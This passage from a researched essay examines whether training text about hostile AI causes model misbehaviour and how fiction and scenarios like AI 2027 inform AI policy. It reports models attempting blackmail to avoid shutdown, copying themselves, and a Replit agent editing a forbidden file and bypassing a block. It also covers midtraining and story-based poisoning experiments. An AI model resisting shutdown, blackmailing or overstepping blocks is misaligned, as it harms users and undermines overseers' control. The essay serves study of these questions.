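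The added documents were also a mixture of research papers, news articles, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction passages and film summaries. When Tice and colleagues tried stories alone, they reported "negative results". One set was 5,219 out-of-copyright works with a good AI written in, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* in which Huck has a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. These stories had much less effect than the mixed documents. The researchers suggest this was because stories spend many of their words on scenery and other characters, and because the mixed documents were closer to the test questions. Kutasov and colleagues had better results with stories, but they used larger models, and their stories were written to embody the rules they wanted Claude to follow.

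A direct test would compare four models that differ only in their initial training text. The first would be trained on ordinary text, the second on the same text without fiction about hostile AI, the third without non-fiction about it, and the fourth without either. Developers would replace the removed text with unrelated material of the same kind, give all four models the same later training, and run the blackmail test on each. Tice and colleagues spent roughly $35,000 on each of their models, but a model capable of taking the blackmail test would cost far more.

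### Goals and scripts

Other explanations give stories a smaller role. In one version of the blackmail test, the model was instructed to serve American interests, and it wrote in its reasoning that it could no longer do so once the company shut it down. An AI could reach that conclusion from the goal alone, without imitating anyone. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) argues this and predicts that the motive will return in another form after training has removed the blackmail. It notes that Anthropic still found models secretly tampering with code and helping a user commit fraud. The fraud is poor evidence for this theory, since helping a user cheat protects neither the model nor its goal.

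The same paper mentions a result that fits the science fiction explanation badly but doesn't settle the matter. Claude was much more likely to attempt blackmail when its reasoning treated the situation as real than when it treated it as a test. One might expect the reverse if Claude was continuing a drama, but characters in a drama also believe their situation is real.

Later training could also produce dangerous habits without any influence from stories about rebellious computers, by rewarding success on hard tasks. The AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* gives the example of an AI agent at the software company Replit. People told it not to edit a certain file. It edited the file anyway, wrote a separate program to get round a block, and then tried to persuade users to make the change for it.

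Gefter, who criticised the captcha story in Quanta Magazine, thinks the people who design such tests script the models' behaviour themselves. In one test, Apollo Research told a model to promote renewable energy and said that "nothing else matters". It then gave the model emails saying that the company was about to replace it, with details of how it might copy itself to another computer. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told an audience that a model that copied itself "really doesn't want to be shut down".

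Gefter's explanation is compatible with Anthropic's, because the testers could supply the opening scene and the training text could supply a familiar ending. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist Gefter interviewed, doubts that AI systems have an instinct for survival, but she warned that systems with access to someone's bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

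Every Claude model since October 2025 has scored zero on the blackmail test, according to The Next Web. The first of them, Claude Haiku 4.5, had trained on very similar scenarios, so its score shows little about how it would behave elsewhere. Later models had not, so their scores are more informative. However, Claude models have since broken into real companies' systems during security tests.

### Does the effect last?

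OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tried to reproduce Tice and colleagues' results on a larger model, about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. Researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 of the good documents and another on 230,000 of the bad ones, and left a third copy alone. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code. On the original two-choice questions, the copies ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. In more realistic tests, the differences mostly disappeared.

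Blackmail was one of two exceptions. In that test, the copy trained on the good documents behaved better than the copy trained on the bad ones, but both behaved better than the copy trained on neither. The other exception was a test of concern for human well-being, in which the copy trained on the bad documents did best. OpenAI suggests that documents about misalignment may make the subject more prominent for a model, whether the AIs in them behave well or badly. The researchers left out safety training to isolate the documents' effect and tried only one kind of document, so the results don't rule out Anthropic's method.

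An experiment with imaginary trading ships shows how easily later training can override what a model has read. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to about 110 billion parameters on documents about dispatchers who choose ships according to a charter of fair rules. They then trained them on 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When the two choices later differed, the largest model followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. When the researchers repeated the training with 164 of the examples (2 per cent) changed to favour profit over the charter, the model followed the charter only 13 per cent of the time, although in conversation it still endorsed the rules about as often as before.

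Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found a similar weakness when they trained a small model to show compassion for animals. Training on documents at first led to a score of 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for sample conversations, but this advantage disappeared after training on 5,000 unrelated examples.

Kutasov and colleagues, by contrast, found that the benefits of their documents survived reinforcement learning, in which a model gets rewards for good answers. But they rewarded harmless behaviour, which the documents also encouraged, whereas OpenAI rewarded correct mathematics and code. Stories and documents may therefore be least dependable when later training doesn't support them, which is when developers would most need them.

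An abstract of Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining* on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, reported that harmless extra training pulled models back towards their earlier behaviour, but the revised paper found no such effect. Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't yet enough public evidence that this kind of training can solve the main difficulties in aligning powerful AI, though they accept that AI companies may use better methods than the published ones.

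### Stories with no AI in them

A model can also pick up habits from stories about people. *Story Imprinting* (2026) describes training GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories in which one person gives another advice. In 100 of them, the person asking for help becomes insulting, and the adviser responds with subtly harmful advice in a friendly tone. After this training, the model gave harmful advice in 16 per cent of conversations in which the user insulted it, and in none where the user stayed polite. In one conversation, it gave sensible advice about a kitchen circuit breaker that kept tripping, then recommended bypassing the breaker after the user insulted it. A model trained only on harmless stories gave harmful advice in 0.9 per cent of conversations with insulting users.

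Another set of stories described advisers whose body language suggested that they disliked spreadsheets, though they never said so and their advice was good. The model trained on these stories became less likely to choose spreadsheet tasks itself.

Models were most influenced by characters who resembled a helpful assistant. In one experiment, helpful characters started talking about bees when someone told them not to do something, and dismissive characters started talking about crows. After training, the model mostly talked about bees. If pretraining works in the same way, HAL could be a worse influence than the Terminator because it is courteous and useful before it starts killing people.

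These results also make it harder to blame science fiction for the blackmail. Crime novels and court reports are full of human blackmailers, and a model could have learned from them to use an executive's secret as leverage. Tice and colleagues' filter would have left most of those texts in place. However, *Story Imprinting* trained finished assistants on a small, concentrated set of stories, which probably has a stronger effect than scattering the same stories throughout pretraining.

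### Should writers worry?

Some people want AI systems to be trained on more positive stories. In *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, Finn (2026) thinks models need stories about robots behaving well. He compares developers to parents who tell their toddlers about every bad decision in history, with only an occasional uplifting tale. Anthropic's experiments give this view some support, though its researchers generated the stories themselves and did not rely on novelists to write differently.

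The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario AI 2027, has heard the complaint that publishing such a scenario could bring about the disaster it describes. It replies that one more story is a tiny share of the text that models learn from, and that any harm is much smaller than the benefit of getting people to think about the future. It also argues that if the problem proves serious, developers can leave such stories out of the training data, which is far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing AI risk. A reader objected that this dismisses the danger too quickly, because a model in an unfamiliar situation may still imitate characters from its pretraining data.

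The figures mostly support the AI Futures Project's view of individual authors. If 40,000 novels' worth of bad examples barely changed a small model's answers, one gloomy novel is unlikely to matter. A whole culture's stories could still have an effect, but no single writer controls those. Developers have much more power because they decide what a model is trained on last. A hundred short stories were enough to change GPT-4.1 when researchers added them at the end of its training.

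Futurism's *Blame Game* complains that Anthropic is blaming humanity at large for Claude's behaviour. That is only partly fair, because Kutasov and colleagues admit to gaps in the company's own safety training. But Anthropic also chose the text it trained Claude on. IFLScience notes that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors who said it had used their work for training without permission or payment. It would be odd to blame those authors for writing about badly behaved robots.

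Removing dark stories has drawbacks too. A model trained without examples of deception may be worse at recognising it. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, good examples also worked far better than removal. Tice and colleagues see a stronger case for removing some technical writing, such as detailed accounts of how developers monitor a model's reasoning, because a model could use these to work out when someone is watching.

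Safety researchers have more reason to be careful than novelists. They often write about real models by name, and an expert who spoke to the AI Futures Project thought this was riskier than writing about AIs in general, because a later model might identify with the one in the text. Published tests can also become less useful once models have trained on them. Kutasov and colleagues used models that had finished pretraining before the blackmail study came out, so none could have been trained on its scenario. Researchers could publish their findings in full and clearly label the test scenarios so that developers can exclude them from training data.

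## Can fiction be written on purpose to improve public decisions about AI?

Some organisations commission or write stories about AI to help people decide what to build and what to regulate. Millions of people have read or watched these stories, but finding out whether anyone made a better decision because of them is much harder than counting the audience.

### Stories written to order

In a 2011 book, Brian David Johnson, then a futurist at the chip maker Intel, set out a method he called science fiction prototyping. An engineer or planner writes a short story about a technology that doesn't exist yet, in five steps:

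1. Choose the technology and describe the world around it.
2. Bring the technology into people's lives.
3. Work out what it does to them, including what goes wrong.
4. Show how they respond or what they change.
5. Ask what the story has taught you about the real design.

A science fiction prototype, a story written to explore a planned technology, is more useful if the technology causes problems. For example, if a character switches off her care robot because it reports every fall to her daughter, engineers can discuss who should get such reports before they build anything. The artificial heart in *Threshold*, by contrast, had to work perfectly because the film was advertising it.

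Researchers run similar exercises under the name "design fiction". For *When Your Boss Is an AI Bot* (2025), they brought managers and workers together for two hours to consider AI agents that stand in for a manager. Participants first recalled three to five occasions when a manager's presence or absence had mattered at work. They then had 15 minutes to write a story about a workplace with these agents, so their plots could draw on conflicts they knew. *Generative AI and News Consumption* (2025) gave more time to criticism, with two four-hour workshops where experts, mostly social scientists, discussed why the inventions in a set of stories might be inadequate and how the world would have to change for the stories to come true. Some of those experts had helped create the stories, so they weren't independent critics.

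*AI 2041* (2021) follows each of its ten stories with a critical essay. The essays are by Kai-Fu Lee, an investor in AI companies who used to run Google's business in China. He chose technologies he expected within twenty years, and the novelist Chen Qiufan wrote the stories about them. In the first story, an Indian family buys insurance from a company whose AI adjusts the premium to their behaviour. The premium rises when the teenage daughter grows close to a boy from a lower caste, although nobody told the AI to consider caste. Lee's essay explains how a system built only to cut the insurer's costs could do this. Readers can compare the plot with Lee's explanation, but he has a financial interest in the industry.

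The Future of Life Institute, the charity whose press coverage repeatedly featured the Terminator, has sponsored hopeful stories. Its Worldbuilding contest asked teams to imagine a plausible, positive world in 2045, in which AI as capable as people had existed for at least five years. The teams wrote short stories set in that world and a timeline of how it came about. Hilden describes one entry in which a central AI distributes goods fairly and another in which digital nations have no territory. The institute also supports a contest for television scripts. The first winner is set in a contented town where AI serves everyone equally, and its drama comes from a once-in-a-generation murder that shakes the residents.

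The same charity made *Slaughterbots* (2017), a frightening film of about eight minutes. In it, a chief executive demonstrates a palm-sized drone that recognises a face and fires an explosive charge into the skull. Swarms of the drones then kill politicians and students. At the end, the computer scientist Stuart Russell tells viewers that the film only combines technologies that already exist, and asks them to help stop such weapons. Campaigners showed it at United Nations talks in Geneva that November.

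The defence analyst Paul Scharre replied that the plot works only if governments mass-produce these drones as weapons of mass destruction, fail to develop defences and let terrorists obtain them. He found these assumptions questionable or fanciful. Russell and his colleagues published a rebuttal. The exchange explained what the danger depends on better than the film did, but far fewer people will have read it.

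### How forecasters wrote *AI 2027*

A scenario is a detailed account of one possible future, written to inform decisions. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows an invented American company, OpenBrain, as its AIs take over the work of improving AI. It has two endings, one in which the race with China continues and humanity dies out, and another in which the company slows down and people survive.

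Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, wrote *AI 2027* with the forecaster Eli Lifland, the researchers Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander, who had earlier defended the idea of superintelligence against Chiang. Kokotajlo had already written a scenario of this kind in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. In it he correctly predicted models that reason step by step in writing, American export controls on AI chips, and training runs costing $100 million, but he also got many things wrong. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander called the 2021 scenario a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

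The team wrote the new scenario one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025, until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of governments and companies, and got comments from more than 100 people. They first wrote the ending in which everyone dies, then added the other to show a more hopeful outcome. Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging.

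In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, Lifland explained how the forecasts became a plot. On the big questions, such as when powerful AI would arrive and whether it would be misaligned, the team tried to write what they thought most likely. A story also needs details, and they knew that each one was improbable. For instance, they had to give the AIs an ultimate goal, and they chose the pursuit of things useful for almost any purpose. Lifland recalled giving this perhaps a 10 or 20 per cent chance. Readers who find the whole story more likely than its main claims are therefore committing the conjunction fallacy.

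Almost a million people visited the website in the first few weeks. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he had read the scenario. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, recommended it because such writing can help people notice important questions, though he added that nobody can predict the future. Critics attacked the mathematical model behind the dates, and the authors admitted some mistakes, including an error in a graph they had shared.

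### What the authors have changed

*AI 2027* makes numerical predictions, so its authors could check them. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measured progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario. For example, they had predicted a score of 85 per cent on a test of programming ability by mid-2025, and the best model scored 74.5 per cent. But OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion they had predicted.

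The scenario's explosive phase begins in January 2027, 21 months after publication. At 65 per cent of the predicted pace, it would take

21 ÷ 0.65 ≈ 32 months

and begin in December 2027. By July 2026 the authors had raised their estimate of the pace to about 75 per cent, which gives 28 months, or August 2027. This assumes a constant pace, and the authors expected changes in both directions.

Their forecasts of when AI will reach particular abilities have moved more. When they published, they considered 2027 the single most likely year for the breakthrough, but thought it would more likely than not come later. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's middle estimate for an AI that could replace a company's programmers was late 2029. The Guardian ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". AI Futures Project complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines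 forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that this and other articles contained substantial errors. By April, according to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had changed that estimate to an earlier date, mid-2028.

The biggest revision came in November 2026. The evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, largely because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI's share of this speed-up put the real world five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of so large a speed-up by November had been less than 4 per cent in even their most aggressive forecast. They concluded that their model had been wrong. They now expect AI to outperform the best teams of human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

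So the date in the title may turn out to be right, though the authors doubted it for a time. Their revisions show that they were much less certain than the story's dated chapters suggest. Being open to revision when new measurements come in is also an advantage over *The Terminator*. The evidence about speed doesn't settle whether AIs would turn on people, which is the part of the plot readers are most likely to remember.

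### Starting from the future people want

In backcasting, people agree on a future they want and then work backwards to find the steps needed to reach it, whereas forecasters start from the present and ask what comes next. A city using backcasting might, for example, want a future in which anyone refused housing benefit by an AI can get a human review within a week.

| Year | What has to be in place |
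|---|---|
| 2036 | A person reviews any disputed refusal within a week. |
| 2034 | The city has enough trained reviewers, with the power to overrule the AI. |
| 2031 | The AI keeps records that a reviewer can understand. |
| 2029 | Experienced caseworkers test the reviews and start training others. |
| 2027 | The city keeps some of its caseworkers when it buys the AI. |

A city that planned forward from the present might dismiss all its caseworkers in 2027 to save money, then find years later that it had nobody who could train the reviewers.

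Vicsek and Pinter recommend backcasting to remedy the imagination gap, because participants have to start by describing a good society. They cite a 2025 exercise by Köves and colleagues in which AI experts came up with "entangled AI", meaning AI closely connected to well-being, nature and justice. This idea is richer than a robot that does the dishes, but it came from experts, so it doesn't show that the Budapest students would have done as well.

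AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has also described a future it wants. In its *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race, make AI research public and delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* recommends this agreement and then works forwards, predicting what would follow if governments adopted it, so it isn't quite backcasting.

The AI Futures Project uses stories to test whether someone can write a plausible account of how a policy would succeed, a method it calls scenario scrutiny. Its paper *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* argues that many proposals fail this test. A proposal to "monitor all large AI projects", for example, sounds complete until the writer has to decide who inspects a secret data centre and what happens when its owner refuses. But the test depends on the writer's honesty, because an author who likes a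 policy can simply write that the inspectors arrive in time.

### What researchers have measured

Visits, views and headlines show that a story reached people, but not that they learned anything true or that a government changed course. Vance's remark is evidence that *AI 2027* reached the White House, but nobody has traced a policy to the scenario. Governments had agreed to hold formal talks on autonomous weapons almost a year before *Slaughterbots* came out, so the film can't have caused the talks.

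No one seems to have published a controlled evaluation of *AI 2041*, *Slaughterbots*, *AI 2027* or the Future of Life Institute's contests. People who use science fiction prototyping publish many stories and workshop descriptions, but these rarely include a comparison with a team that spent the same time in an ordinary planning meeting.

Participants tend to enjoy such workshops. The 31 people in *Negotiating Future Visions with AI-Generated Images in Cooperative Design Workshops* (2026) made pictures of future life with an AI system and discussed them in groups. They agreed that the workshop had broadened their imagination of future technology, with an average rating of 2.26 on a scale from −3 to +3. They also thought the pictures matched the futures they had in mind better after the discussion (1.87) than before it (1.00). These ratings were their own opinions straight after the event,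 and the exercise used images instead of stories. A stronger test would have had other people compare the futures participants described before and after the workshop, without knowing which were which.

Judging the stories is also difficult. For *Dancing with the Unexpected and Beyond* (2022), five raters scored design fictions on qualities such as plausibility, but the researchers doubted that any single standard could evaluate design fiction. A high plausibility score also wouldn't show that a story had helped anyone make a decision.

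Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos came closer to testing a policy in *Simulating Policy Impacts* (2024). They had a language model write short stories about harm from AI in the news media, then rewrite them as if the transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act were in force. The 234 people who rated the stories judged that the rules would reduce harm to jobs and well-being but do little for security or social cohesion. The method can show which benefits people find believable, but not whether the rules would work, because the model generated the rules' effects in each story. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (2026) applies a similar method on a larger scale and has the same limitation.

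Some evidence suggests that stories help people deliberate. *Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) tested AI-written stories that combined residents' comments on a civic decision. Readers felt more respect and trust when the stories were about residents' experiences than when they were mostly opinions. The type of story didn't change readers' positions or what they took into account. More respect may be valuable in a debate about AI, but these stories were based on real experience, and nobody has experienced life in 2040. Some participants were also upset to learn that an AI had written the stories.

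The story-writing program that Ashkinaze and colleagues tested made problems feel closer, even to people who disliked AI. But people who feel closer to a problem don't necessarily judge it better.

Researchers could run a fair test of *AI 2027* at relatively low cost. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) randomly assigned AI experts to one of four readings, including a vivid near-future scenario and an ordinary news article. Researchers could similarly give officials either *AI 2027* or a plain summary of its forecasts, then ask them to estimate probabilities and find the flaws in a draft law. If the story helped, its readers would find more real flaws than the summary's readers, without becoming overconfident that the plot would come true.

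### Advocacy and the crowding out of other futures

Sponsors of a story usually want something from it. The Future of Life Institute made *Slaughterbots* because it wanted a treaty, so it had no reason to include a scene in which a cheap net stops the drones. The film was open about its purpose, which partly answers this concern, but a viewer who sees a clip without Russell's closing appeal may not know that it comes from a campaign.

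A vivid scenario can skew readers' judgment even when its author is trying to be neutral. The American think tank Brookings (2020) warns of anchoring, in which people base all their later estimates of a risk on their first one, and says it is more likely when planners use only one scenario. Someone who starts from *AI 2027* may argue about whether the date should be 2027 or 2030 and never consider a future in which progress stalls. The scenario's second ending helps only a little, because both endings start from roughly the same premises.

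Government planners often write several scenarios for this reason. The *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* from GO-Science, the British government's science office, contains five, along with research on how the public saw them. *The future of AI*, from the European think tank CFG, also has five, ranging from a new slump in AI to an intelligence explosion. A minister can ask which policies would work in every scenario in a set. But scenarios written as a balanced set are less gripping, and neither set is nearly as famous as *AI 2027*.

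In *Plan A*, Larsen (2026) also calls for more scenarios, including detailed accounts of rival plans. He points out that no other major proposal for managing very powerful AI has been publicly described in this way. The *AI 2027* team also promised thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternatives to its own story. Encouraging alternatives is a good answer to the charge of crowding out if people read them, but a prize doesn't ensure that a competing scenario will reach a million readers.

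Hopeful fiction has a different problem, because a story about an AI that cures diseases and runs a peaceful city may work as an advertisement for companies that promise such machines, especially if it leaves out who owns the AI.

### Chiang's advice to writers

The novelist Charlie Jane Anders worries that any story about a machine with feelings will help AI companies. She raised this with Chiang in October 2026 and published their conversation as *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype*. Self-aware computers are a good way to write about consciousness, slavery and labour. Nobody expects a story about time travel to advertise a real time machine, but when Anders mentions one of her fictional AIs, people ask what it has to do with ChatGPT.

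Chiang told her that no author can guarantee a correct reading. "You cannot adjust for readers who are arbitrarily bad at reading," he said, after naming Elon Musk as one such reader. He suggested some ways to make misreading less likely. An author can write directly about the failings of language models, or invent an AI whose solutions to climate change are all terrible. An author can also place sentient machines in the distant future, an alternate past or an entirely different world, so that they don't resemble a product that might soon be released. Or the author can explain the science behind the fictional mind in detail, as writers did in mid-twentieth-century magazines, to make clear that it isn't a language model. Even a detailed explanation may not prevent misreading, since readers compare Chiang's digients with today's AI although his novella explains how differently they learn.

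The advice also has a drawback for anyone who wants fiction to inform policy. A story set a thousand years from now is harder to mistake for an advertisement, but also harder to use in a discussion about next year's law. That may not matter to writers examining what makes someone a person, but those who want to warn about a product that companies are already selling probably need to stay near the present. A story in which that product can do nothing well would also mislead readers, by understating what it can do.

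### The case for writing more

Supporters of commissioned fiction can answer that companies, studios and campaigners are already telling stories about AI, and that if others stay silent, those groups will have the subject to themselves. "You can't mitigate risks that you can't imagine," Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute told Hilden. She thinks people also can't bring about good futures they can't imagine. One of the Budapest students wanted hopeful stories for a similar reason, fearing that without them people would keep adapting to new technology instead of developing it for a future they wanted.

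Chubb and colleagues prefer realistic stories, and they want readers to consider who is telling a story, in what genre and for what purpose. Readers can ask the same questions about hopeful fiction. Vicsek and Pinter favour what scholars call critical utopias, which describe a better society but acknowledge its faults. They don't want stories that hide inequality behind clever machines. The story of the town with the murder might qualify as a critical utopia if the script examines who controls the AI.

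The historian and novelist Ada Palmer thinks people in a crisis look to the past as well as the future for alternatives. In *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026), she and Ken Liu discuss what human flourishing might look like. Beatrice Erkers, who runs a programme to spread constructive visions of the future, was surprised by how much they talked about work. A hopeful story that deals with work has to show what people do all day and how they live. The students in Budapest mostly left these details out.

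Vicsek and Pinter accept that such visions will achieve little if they reach only experts, and suggest taking them to schools and filmmakers. None of the hopeful works their students named was a contest entry.
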